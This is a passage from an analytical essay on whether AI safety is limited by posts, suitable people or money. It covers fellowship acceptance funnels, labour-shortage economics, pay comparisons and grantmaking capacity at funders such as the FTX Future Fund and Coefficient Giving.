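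Figures from individual programmes are mostly a little higher. Pivotal, a research fellowship, put its rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and called rates below 5% very common. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the MATS acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Counting only applicants who completed every stage raises the 2025 figure to about 7%.

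For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a complete breakdown.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited by a mentor to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's stream | 189 | 8.6% |
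| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list. This is the closest figure in the data to a count of suitable people without a place. If all 63 were good enough, MATS could have offered about 50% more places without lowering its standard. That is an upper limit, because a mentor may rank eight people but want only the first three.

The largest cut came earlier, when nearly 1,200 people who had passed the first screening did not reach the mentors, mostly because of scores that a language model had assigned to their applications. For MATS's largest track, which covers experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the available projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it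 was distant.

Suppose two applicants each earn 80 out of 100 on all three parts, but one comes from a distant field:

directly relevant: 0.5 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 80

distant: 0.5 × (0.6 × 80) + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64

The 16-point gap may fairly predict that the newcomer would struggle in a short fellowship, or it may screen out a good researcher who needed a month to learn the subject. We can't tell which from the funnel, because it doesn't show how the people cut at this stage would have done. MATS is analysing the round to improve the next one. Zurek found that fellowship staff were usually very sceptical of letting AI review applications, except perhaps to reject obvious mismatches.

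Acceptance rates can fall without it becoming harder for suitable people to get in. Pivotal had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025, and one observer guessed that acceptance rates had stayed roughly constant across the field for about two years because programmes grew along with interest. Some people also take part in more than one programme. An analysis of former fellows found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Anyone who completes two fellowships in 2026 could be counted twice in the figure of 2,000 to 2,500.

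### One thousand people and ten programmes

The same problem is much larger for applications, since people who want a fellowship often apply to several. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places, every programme accepts 3% of its applicants. But there are 300 places altogether, so if nobody takes more than one, 30% of the people get in.

The 30% is a maximum. How many people actually receive an offer depends on how much the programmes agree about whom they want.

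| How the programmes choose | Acceptance rate at each | People with at least one offer | Places left empty if nobody uses a waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| They all pick different people | 3% | 300 | 0 |
| Each picks at random | 3% | about 263 | about 37 |
| They all pick the same 30 people | 3% | 30 | 270 |

The middle figure comes from the chance of ten rejections in a row, which is 0.97^10, or about 74%. The other 26% of people receive at least one offer. In practice, programmes look for some of the same qualities, so the result without waiting lists would probably lie between the last two rows.

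The example gives another possible reason for Zurek's empty places. Programmes that compete for the same few applicants can be left with unfilled places even though hundreds of suitable people remain, particularly if refusals arrive too late to call anyone from a waiting list. That would not explain empty places at programmes that deliberately made too few offers. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many offers each programme made and how many people refused them.

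If every programme accepted exactly 3% of applications, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would correspond to between 67,000 and 83,000 applications. Nobody has published how many people submitted them. If the average person applied to ten programmes, there were only about 7,000 to 8,000 applicants and about 30% got a place, whereas if the average was two, there were more than 30,000 applicants and around 6% got a place. Programmes could work out the number of applicants by comparing encrypted lists of email addresses, without showing one another who had applied.

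Applying to many programmes makes sense for each person, even if it inflates the total number of applications. Suppose someone thinks a fellowship is worth £10,000 to them and has a 3.5% chance of getting it. The application is worth £350, so if it takes five hours, they should apply as long as they value their time at less than £70 an hour. The first application may take far longer. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, including 13 on questions from particular mentors. Later applications were easier because other programmes asked similar questions and the applicant could mostly reuse the answers. When applying is easier, people submit more applications, so acceptance rates can fall without any change in the number of people or places.

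### Experienced people trying to get in

Fellowship data mostly cover people early in their careers. The interviewers who had earlier spoken to eight people about operations and management hiring published 25 more interviews in 2026. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, and seven were with people who lead organisations or help them recruit. The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government, technology and health care.

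The new interviews support Zurek's anecdotal report that generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants. One organisation had 670 applicants for a single special-projects role. Reading their applications would take 56 hours at five minutes each, or less than six hours at 30 seconds each, the pace one interviewee reported.

The employers disagreed about the quality of their applicants. One regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Another found that people with impressive operational résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Some applicants had used AI to match their résumés so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't discuss the experience listed on them. All these employers could report hundreds of applicants, but the one with 20 promising people might need another post, while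 the one with misleading résumés needs a better first test.

Several professionals described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others had interviewers with little experience of the work they were assessing, and one described a work test that covered different skills from those in the job description. Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep trying. Five had put their effort into independent projects instead.

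Most of these professionals volunteered after reading the interviewers' first article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work in the field from those still looking. The interviews can't be used to estimate how many experienced people AI safety loses, but they include examples of people who sincerely tried to answer the call for senior staff, and of hiring practices that could have discouraged them whether or not they were suitable.

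### Too few posts, too few suitable people or poor selection?

A high ratio of applicants to hires has at least three possible causes, which can all be present in the same round.

| Explanation | What is true of the rejected applicants | What somebody should count |
|---|---|---|
| Too few posts | The employer would have been happy to hire several of them | Runners-up the employer would have hired for an identical second post |
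| Too few suitable people | Very few could do the job, even with ordinary training | Applicants who meet a standard set before the round, and posts still empty after a full search |
| Poor selection | Some could do the job, but the employer didn't notice | Rejected applicants who succeed in a fair second assessment or a similar job elsewhere |

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* takes the first view and attributes low acceptance to a lack of capacity. The MATS waiting list gives that view some support. To test it in ordinary hiring, employers could record, when they close a round, how many of the other applicants they would have been willing to hire for a second, similar post with its own funding and supervision. This would take almost no effort, because they would still remember the finalists. If the number was usually three or four, the field would need more posts,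 though one would still have to find out whether a shortage of money or of senior supervisors was limiting them.

If employers usually say they would have hired none of their other applicants for a second post, there might be few suitable people, but the employers might also have rejected good ones by mistake. An organisation with a bad work test would sincerely report that nobody else was good enough, so the question about a second post has to be combined with a check on selection. An employer could take 50 rejected applications at random and ask an experienced outsider to assess them without knowing the original verdict. If the outsider would have interviewed ten of them, the first reviewers probably missed some good people.

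Disagreement alone doesn't prove anyone made a mistake. Zurek notes that even similar fellowships such as MATS and Astra may look for different profiles, so each could reasonably reject people the other wants. The outsider therefore needs to judge applications against the original job. A stronger but slower test would be to follow the rejected finalists for a couple of years and see how many did comparable work well.

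Open Philanthropy's hiring round shows how the three explanations can apply at once. Its managers had more strong applicants than they could train, which resembles a shortage of posts. The jobs required a rare ability to do undefined work with little guidance, so candidates who were ready may have been scarce. The managers also admitted that some of their tests were poor. A donor who read only that five people had been hired from many hundreds of applications might have paid to train more analysts, but Muehlhauser's account suggests that better training materials and clearer tests would have helped more.

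### Estimates of unfilled posts

No published count can currently support a single figure for the number of jobs the field cannot fill. Zurek's most recent good estimate of how many people work on AI safety dated from 2023, and the review said the field still lacked a reliable figure for 2026. Without knowing how many people already have jobs, one can't turn a guess about the vacancy rate into a number of vacancies.

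If the field employs 1,500 people and 5% of posts are empty, there are about 80 unfilled jobs, but if it employs 3,000 and 20% are empty, there are 750. Both sets of assumptions may sound plausible, and neither estimate is based on observed vacancies. Counting advertisements would be better, but the count would include expressions of interest, miss unadvertised searches like Open Philanthropy's in 2019, and fail to distinguish newly opened posts from those that employers have been unable to fill.

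A usable estimate of vacancies would list each post and its employer, when the search began, and whether the employer had the money and a manager for the new person. It should also state how long a post must stay open to count as hard to fill, such as six months. A funder who hears that AI safety has hundreds of unfilled jobs could start by asking for these details on 20 of them.

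## What salaries can show

A job that stays vacant at $120,000 a year might fill within a week at $250,000. Counts of vacancies and applicants don't show the effect of pay, so economists who hear of a shortage usually ask what has happened to pay. If employers want more people than they can find, they should bid up pay, which should attract newcomers and lead some employers to manage with fewer staff. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* argues that trouble hiring at the wages on offer is therefore poor evidence of a shortage lasting years or decades. Anyone who claims such a shortage has to explain why pay has not risen, or why higher pay has not ended it.

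### Engineers in the 1950s

Many Americans in the 1950s believed that their country was short of engineers. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, pointed out that people meant different things by "shortage". Some meant that the country had fewer engineers than it needed for a goal such as fighting a major war. Others meant that employers wanted more engineers than they could hire at the going salary, which can last only if something holds salaries down. Blank and Stigler preferred to define a shortage as a period when the number of available workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at the salaries of the recent past. Salaries then rise, and employers give some of the work to people with less training.

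On this definition, a shortage of engineers should have made their pay rise faster than other people's. Relative to the average employee's pay, it fell by about a third between 1929 and the early 1950s. Engineers' salaries jumped after the Korean War began and military research expanded, but other salaries rose almost as fast. Between 1950 and 1953, starting pay rose by 25.0% for engineering graduates and 24.8% for accounting graduates, while manufacturing workers' earnings rose by 22.8%. Blank and Stigler concluded that there was no evidence of a substantial shortage.

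Their conclusion depends on engineers being willing to change jobs and employers competing for them. They found that a quarter of engineers had changed industry at least once between 1939 and 1946, and that the largest private employer had only about 2% of the profession. The Air Force had the right to review the salaries its contractors paid. They argued that if it kept those salaries low, the contractors would run short of engineers but the rest of the market would not.

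*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) explains how a shortage can persist while pay is rising. *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999) summarises the conditions: demand rises quickly and keeps rising, supply responds weakly, and the market is slow to react. An employer needs time to notice that it can't hire at the current salary and to decide to pay more. Workers need time to hear of the better offer and act on it, and by then demand has grown again.

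Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics by assuming that pay rises in proportion to the number of unfilled posts. In the simplest version, with a single market, let *e* be the number of extra posts employers want each year at any given salary, *s* the number of unfilled posts that each extra $10,000 of pay eliminates, and *k* the yearly rise in pay per unfilled post, in units of $10,000. In the long run:

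unfilled posts = e ÷ (k × s)

yearly rise in pay = e ÷ s

Suppose employers want ten more research leads every year, and each extra $10,000 in pay reduces the number of unfilled posts by five, partly by attracting people and partly by reducing the number employers want. For every unfilled post, employers raise pay by $1,000 a year, so *k* is 0.1. The number of unfilled posts climbs towards 20 and levels off, because pay is then rising by $20,000 a year, which removes ten unfilled posts a year, the same number that growing demand adds.

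If employers reacted twice as fast, only ten posts would stay empty, but pay would still rise by $20,000 a year. A trend in pay can therefore show that demand is growing faster than supply without showing how many posts are empty. If employers never raised pay, the number of empty posts would grow by ten every year, but an economist who looked only at salaries would conclude that there was no shortage.

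### False alarms and late responses

Rising pay can also suggest a shortage where there is none. Veneri checked 68 American occupations for fast employment growth, fast pay growth and low unemployment between 1992 and 1997. Seven occupations met all three conditions. One was special education teachers, whose median earnings had risen by 24%, against 13% for all occupations, and other reports confirmed a shortage of them. Veneri found little or no supporting evidence of shortages in the other six, which included pilots and marketing managers.

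Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, also looked at what employers do. An employer that is really short of staff should recruit more widely, offer bonuses, train people, lower its minimum requirements or turn down work. An AI safety organisation that has done none of these has weak grounds for saying that the people it needs don't exist.

Where pay does rise, it can produce many more workers. Oil companies had hired few petroleum engineers for decades, but demand jumped early this century and they raised starting salaries. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy*, report that the number of graduates began to climb within two or three years and by 2015 was five times its 2005–2006 level. Two leading university departments tried to limit the expansion, but others admitted more students. At about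 the time oil prices fell, universities were producing more graduates than the industry was hiring.

This suggests that money can create specialists, but the evidence concerns beginners, and AI safety already has a surplus of them. Higher pay can quickly ease a shortage of experienced people only by drawing them from other jobs.

### What pay data would be needed for AI safety

Applying Blank and Stigler's test to AI safety requires knowing what the same job has paid over several years and what similar work has paid elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a reliable series of such data, and some of the pay tables that circulate in the field are their authors' estimates. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, an essay on effective altruist organisations in general, likewise found little hard data on how their pay compared with what candidates could earn elsewhere. No one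 can currently say with confidence how far pay in AI safety has risen relative to pay for comparable work.

Public documents could fill part of the gap. Job advertisements often state a salary range, but not what the person hired negotiated, and a company's range may leave out valuable shares. American nonprofits' tax filings give actual pay, but only for leaders and the best-paid staff, and they appear long after the year they describe. Government pay scales are easy to track over time but hard to interpret, because rules set them. Veneri gives the example of school systems that pay all teachers on one scale and so cannot match what private employers offer mathematics graduates. A government AI institute tied to a civil service scale could have the same problem for years without any sign of it in its salaries.

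The result also depends on which salaries are compared. Suppose a nonprofit raises a research engineer's salary from $130,000 to $170,000 while pay for similar engineers in industry rises from $250,000 to $400,000. The nonprofit's raise is unusually large compared with those of most charity workers, which looks like a sign of a shortage. But the salary has fallen from 52% of the industry figure to under 43%, which looks like a surplus on Blank and Stigler's test, even though the nonprofit would probably find it harder to hire than before. Barnow and colleagues warn that the comparison can fail if the other occupation is also hard to recruit for, or if something other than the market sets pay.

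Both problems are likely in AI safety. Industry competes for many of the same engineers, and Coefficient Giving supplies much of the philanthropic money. A funder of that size could hold down nonprofit pay, even if it only questioned unusually high salaries, much as the Air Force might have held down its contractors' pay. Blank and Stigler suggested that if pay were effectively controlled, salaries would vary less among the controlled employers than elsewhere and would tend to move together. Somebody with access to several nonprofits' payrolls could check for this.

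### When laboratories raise pay

Pay at the leading AI companies is an especially poor guide to shortages in safety. Arrow modelled several labour markets that are connected because a mathematician can do some of a physicist's work and an employer can replace one kind of engineer with another. Higher pay in one market draws workers away from the rest. Arrow showed that pay then usually rises in all of them, even those where demand has not increased.

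Engineers who train large AI models can often work either on making the models more capable or on making them safer. If companies compete harder for capabilities engineers, their safety teams will have to pay more to keep their staff. Safety salaries would then rise steeply even if demand for safety research had not grown.

If a nonprofit employs ten engineers at $200,000 each and three leave for companies that offer $400,000, it has three vacancies even though the number of people who can do its work is the same. Training three more engineers may not help for long if the companies hire them too. If the three who left joined safety teams, another safety employer gained part of what the nonprofit lost.

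It would be more useful to compare pay for safety and capabilities jobs at the same company, at the same level and in the same city. If safety pay rose faster, that would suggest growing demand for safety skills in particular. Equal rises would prove little, because a company with one pay scale for all its technical staff would raise both together even if its safety jobs were much harder to fill.

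### Why leaders don't offer more

The leaders who valued recent hires at millions of dollars were paying them far less. The two figures are consistent because an employer only has to pay enough to attract and keep someone, however valuable the work. It is harder to explain why a leader would leave a valuable post empty rather than add $50,000 to the offer.

One reason is fairness to existing staff. According to *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, when 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2017 how they might spend more on attracting talent, about a third worried that paying a newcomer more would oblige them to raise other salaries. Suppose five people earn $120,000 each, and a sixth would join them for $200,000. If the other five must be paid the same, the new hire costs $200,000 plus five raises of $80,000, or $600,000 a year. A leader who thinks the person's work is worth $500,000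 a year would be right not to make the offer, unless the raises also stopped good people from leaving.

Blank and Stigler rejected a similar argument about engineers, on the grounds that competition already forced firms to pay experienced staff the market rate. The argument is more convincing for nonprofits, whose staff have often accepted less than they could earn elsewhere.

Convention also keeps pay down. The same essay cites a study of more than 27,000 American nonprofits, in which chief executives' pay depended strongly on what similar-sized organisations paid and only modestly on their performance. If every board matches what similar organisations pay, and donors treat a low salary as a sign of thrift, a charity that offers much more will look wasteful even if the extra money gets it a far better leader.

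Some leaders fear that high pay would attract people who don't care about the work. One said in the 2017 survey that a raise was unlikely to help because "the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones." *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues, however, that willingness to work for little is a poor measure of altruism or suitability. It quotes Karnofsky's observation, from his time at GiveWell, that some people need substantially more pay than others even when they strongly believe in the mission. A commenter under *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* also saw no particular reason to think low pay was the best way to ensure that staff made research and hiring decisions in line with an organisation's values.

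Low pay puts off experienced people most. They are more likely to have children and a mortgage, and may have to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A recent graduate gives up much less and may care more about joining an admired group. Low pay could therefore help explain why AI safety employers report plenty of juniors and few people to supervise them. But a field that has grown quickly would have few senior people at any salary, so the shortage does not prove that pay is the cause.

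### Can money buy capacity?

The best-known argument that higher spending would not solve the problem comes from GiveWell's 2013 *We can't (simply) buy capacity*, about its own charity research. GiveWell had enough money to hire and was trying to. But the demands on senior staff's time were so heavy that hiring often reduced what the organisation could do in the short term, and some hires took up more of that time than they ever saved. The same demands on senior staff appear in the effective altruist surveys.

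GiveWell also found it hard to choose people. Some of its outstanding employees had looked borderline on their résumés and in interviews, while some apparent stars had been poor fits. It could buy bookkeeping and simple web development fairly easily because it could define the work and check the results. Research was much harder to buy, and staff usually had to do a new kind of research themselves before they could teach it. Sometimes the obstacle was a lack of suitable work for a newcomer.

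Money still mattered to GiveWell, but a single large gift was not much use. Hiring someone could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of the search to their first day, and GiveWell hoped people would stay for several years, so it needed to know that donations would continue. The time and long-term funding that hiring requires may also explain why some organisations, as 80,000 Hours later noticed, value their recent hires highly but do not keep hiring.

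GiveWell's account explains why more hires at the same salary may add little, but it doesn't establish what a much higher salary would do. GiveWell said it had consistently hired people for far less than they could earn in business, and a commenter asked whether it was missing anyone who could not afford to accept. Another commenter guessed that, beyond a certain point, higher pay would mainly attract people less interested in the work. A reviewer quoted in agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* asked whether organisations "desperate" for researchers had raised salaries a lot, and suggested that any that could not afford to were really short of funding.

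Higher pay is most likely to help where it changes who applies. Another $100,000 won't give a director more hours to train a beginner, but it might attract a research manager from industry who needs little training and can take over some of the supervision. GiveWell would probably be cautious even about this, since it thought its managers had to know its work well. In AI safety, the success of such a hire may depend on whether the job is closer to running an ordinary machine learning team or to setting the direction of a new kind of research.

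Few organisations appear to have tested whether much higher pay would help them fill posts. One that had failed to fill a post could reopen the search with the same description and advertising but 50% more pay. Assessors would apply the same standard to candidates from both rounds, without knowing which round each came from. If several people from the second round passed, the old salary was probably part of the problem. A single search could succeed by luck, so several organisations would need to try this and publish their failures as well as their successes. They should also record changes to other salaries, because paying $60,000 more to fill one post could lead to $400,000 of raises for other staff, making the hire much more expensive.

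## Unspent money, funding gaps and changes in funding

In the example of mentors and juniors, $1.5 million of a $7.5 million budget went unspent because there were too few mentors. A real foundation may have unspent money because it can't find good projects, because it is saving, or because nobody has had time to read the applications, and its accounts would look the same in each case.

### Why a funder might not spend

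| Reason | What else one would observe | What would get more good work funded |
|---|---|---|
| Too few good projects | Staff read every application and reject most on merit; other funders reject them too; grantees return money because they cannot hire | More founders and senior staff |
| Saving for later | The funder sets a yearly limit and keeps to it even in a year of strong applications | A case for spending sooner |
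| A high bar | The funder turns down projects it considers useful, and some do well with money from elsewhere | A lower bar, or other donors |
| Too little grantmaker time | Long queues, closed calls for proposals, and spending that rises when new staff arrive | More grantmakers, or quicker decisions |
| Donors' restrictions | Rejections cluster by subject, country or legal status, whatever the quality | Donors with different restrictions |

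Several of these explanations can apply at once, and one can be mistaken for another. For example, a grantmaker with a week to read three hundred applications may reject every unfamiliar one and say the rejections reflect a high bar. Outsiders usually see only the funder's total spending and the explanation it gives.

### $46 billion and 7,400 people

Benjamin Todd's *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, July 2021) compares effective altruism's funding with its membership. It estimates that donors had committed about $46 billion to the whole movement, including AI safety, and that the movement had about 7,400 active members. About $22.5 billion of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which Open Philanthropy advised. Another $16.5 billion was the expected giving of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

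The movement was spending about $420 million a year, or 0.9% of the $46 billion total. But the spending estimate dated from early 2020, while the total included large gains in technology shares and cryptocurrencies since then. Much of the total was also not cash, and Todd warned that the price of FTX would probably crash if its founders tried to sell a large part of their stakes.

Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with what he described as semi-made-up numbers. He assumed that donors could spend 2% of their capital a year forever, and that they would employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each:

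2015: 2% of $10 billion − 750 people × $100,000 = $125 million a year

2021: 2% of $50 billion − 2,250 people × $100,000 = $775 million a year

The result is sensitive to the assumed total funding and cost per person. If total funding is $30 billion, roughly what Todd's total would have been without FTX, the overhang falls to $375 million. If each person also costs $300,000, which may be more realistic for senior researchers with computing costs, the overhang becomes a shortfall of $75 million. The calculation ignores what donors spend on people outside the movement.

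Todd concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them or evaluate grants. He would typically have preferred one person well suited to such a role to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. He also noted that biosecurity already had a conventional field that could use new money, whereas AI safety had to create one, so its funds took longer to spend.

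Open Philanthropy's grants grew from about $30 million a year around 2014–2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then deliberately held them steady for several years to evaluate its progress and build up its staff, which explains some of the unspent money. A funder that does this is saving money while short of grantmakers, even if good projects are waiting.

### The FTX Future Fund

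The next year came close to the experiment described at the start, adding money and counting the new posts. FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, but only 76 of these, worth $20 million, were for AI.

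The Future Fund's June update compared the results of several ways of spending money with what the fund had hoped for. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 (4%). It had hoped to attract technology founders who cared about the long-term future but had never worked on it. Few applied, and most of the interesting applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. Proposals for projects that could grow very large were also "worse than expected". This suggests that money alone did not quickly produce founders, though three weeks is a short time for someone with a job to plan a new organisation.

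The fund also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them recommend grants. By mid-June they had made 168 grants worth $31 million. The fund would not otherwise have known about most of these opportunities, and granting a dollar this way took less than half as much staff time as granting it through the open call. Here the limit seems to have been the number of people looking for projects. However, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by then, though most had had their budgets for only about ten weeks.

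Individuals' time was the easiest thing to fund. A regrantor found a paper by the law student Braden Leach, and the fund approved a grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose biosecurity policy over a law firm. Regrantors also made more than twenty grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research and study, primarily in AI safety. Through the open call, the fund gave $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician, his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory. New organisations were also starting, but in June the fund thought it was too early to judge them.

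FTX collapsed in November, nine months after the fund's launch. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, the fund's staff resigned, saying they believed it could not honour the grants it had promised, and about $160 million of the promised money was never paid. According to the EA Forum's page, the fund made about $100 million in grants over its whole existence, less than it had reported by June. These totals are too inconsistent to show how much work stopped.

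After its collapse, FTX also sued Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum and a conference venue in Berkeley. Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, reports that Lightcone found it very hard to raise money from anyone until it settled the case, and that the settlement was expensive. If Lightcone's staff had shrunk, one could not attribute the whole loss to the missing grants. A proper test would compare staff numbers at organisations that had been promised money with those at similar organisations that had not, over the two years after the collapse.

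### A small fund with many applications

In *April 2023*, Bergal (2023) announced that she would step down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund by the end of October and that the fund was looking for more managers. It then had four permanent managers and five guest managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites another of Bergal's posts from that year, which attributed a significant shortage of capacity at the fund to structural problems such as fast turnover of managers.

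Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that over the next eleven months the fund received 825 applications, accepted 159 and paid out 141 grants worth $5.4 million, an average of about $38,000 each. If each application took five hours to assess, the reviews alone would have needed about two and a half people working full-time.

A small grant can take nearly as much work as a large one. At the Future Fund, the 119 grants of less than $50,000 made up 45% of all grants but only about 1.5% of the money. A fund that specialises in small grants can therefore run out of staff time while spending very little.

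The published figures don't show whether an additional manager or an additional million dollars would have let the Long-Term Future Fund make more grants. When the fund later announced a grant round for early 2025, it expected to postpone most of the promising applications it already had until then. A shortage of either staff time or money could explain this, because comparing applications side by side saves reviewers' time and also helps a fund choose when it cannot afford everything it likes. The fund could clarify which mattered more by reporting how many applications it approved in principle but could not pay for.

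### Good projects without money

By December 2024 Todd was urging donors to fund AI safety. He argued in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which 80,000 Hours republished in January 2025, that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT but its funding had not kept up. This contradicts his earlier view less than it seems to, because in 2021 he was comparing the movement's total wealth with its membership, and he was now looking at particular organisations and who could fund them.

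More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might be sentient. Political campaigns could not take its money because foundations may not contribute to them, and many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American funder. Todd guessed that organisations in these categories could access only about a quarter of the available money and had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others.

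He had seen this as one of twelve recommenders in a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round. The round's method is unusually relevant to bottlenecks because recommenders assess marginal value directly. For each application, they specify how useful the next dollar would be and how that changes as the organisation receives more. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, specifies in the same way how much to rely on each recommender, and software simulates the allocation.

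Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives a final figure of $19.86 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million the fund had expected to distribute. A donor who spends more than planned after seeing the applications probably found them better than expected, and the extra spending is stronger evidence than a recommender's opinion.

The fund also used the recommenders' answers to estimate where another $5 million or $10 million would have gone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* lists organisations that would have gained at least $100,000 or a tenth of what they had asked for. A list like this is more useful to a new donor than a total of unmet requests. Todd warned that the list was not very reliable, because recommenders had thought less carefully about money they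 did not expect to give.

Recommenders also disagreed about which projects were good. The round had three tracks, each with its own recommenders and budget. Recommenders in the main track recommended $1.05 million for the Center for AI Safety, while those in the "freedom" track recommended $19,000. For the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, the main track's recommenders recommended $71,000 and the freedom track's recommended $352,000. The freedom track had the smaller budget, so budget size can't explain its larger recommendation for the AI Futures Project.

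Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was on the freedom track, had also been a recommender in 2021, when he saw few great opportunities and gave out as much as he could find good uses for. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly every applicant wanted to grow. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) reported still more strong applications in the next round, many from organisations growing beyond what the fund could support.

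Mowshowitz's account is one of the few in which the same person judges similar applications several years apart. His standards may have changed as AI came to seem more urgent, and he admits he did not have time to investigate every promising applicant. He and Todd were also describing the same 2024 round, so their accounts only partly confirm each other. Still, the change he describes is large, and Tallinn's extra spending is consistent with it.

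In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving claims that it can typically recommend projects to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound good. But if the estimate is even roughly right, an extra dollar achieves more from some funders than from others, partly because donors without Good Ventures' restrictions can fund projects it can't.

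### How much more could eleven organisations use?

In its survey of leaders at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, Rethink Priorities also asked how much funding their organisations could absorb. It asked them to imagine a very large new funder offering a one-year grant that would support them up to the point where their "marginal spending would be less than half as cost-effective as it is now".

The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a mean of $7.84 million and a median of $5 million. The total and mean imply eleven organisations. Rethink Priorities averaged the answers of colleagues from the same organisation and left out one very high answer from somebody who would have passed the money on to other groups. The organisations build and support effective altruism, and may not have worked on AI safety. A separate survey of smaller organisations had only five answers, with a median of $1 million.

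The $86.25 million is not a funding gap, because the question sets a stopping point relative to each organisation's own current spending. If one organisation now produces 10 units of good per $1,000 and another produces 2, the first would accept money until it was producing 5, and the second until it was producing 1. A funder whose other grants produce 4 would fund the first organisation's whole request and none of the second's, but the total includes both.

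The answers also depend on how large an organisation already is. Suppose each 1% increase in its budget reduces the value of a marginal dollar by about *h*%. The grant at which that value halves is then:

grant = current budget × (2^(1/h) − 1)

An organisation with $5 million should ask for an additional $5 million if *h* is 1, about $2.1 million if *h* is 2, and $15 million if *h* is 0.5. Leaders rarely have data that could distinguish these cases. The published totals would be more useful if each answer came with the organisation's current budget and a list of what it would buy first.

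In the same survey, leaders thought on average that the movement should spend about 12% of its money each year, with answers ranging from 5% to 25%. The median answer to a similar question at a leaders' meeting in 2020 was 3%. Leaders' views on saving may have changed, although the respondents were different and FTX's collapse had reduced the movement's funds in the meantime. Still, few leaders seem to have wanted large savings by 2024.

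### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026), Hazell, a former grantmaker, argued that the field had too few people making grants. He estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90.

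Hazell wrote that these 30 to 60 grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected more than $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million that year. He had just spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, where he regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them. He was about to join Astralis Foundation, another funder.

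Two months later, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving made the case more strongly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), which advertised jobs there. He expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that person the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for AI governance proposals so its staff could spend time finding founders and helping them start projects.

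The blogger Scott Alexander, another recommender in the 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund round, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including MATS and the AI testing groups METR and Apollo Research. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't find such groups if the fund's temporary recommenders could do so in a month or two.

Muehlhauser's reply is useful because it gives several reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

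- It may want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and other funders' money is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's current bar.
- Its needs may have grown since its last grant, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

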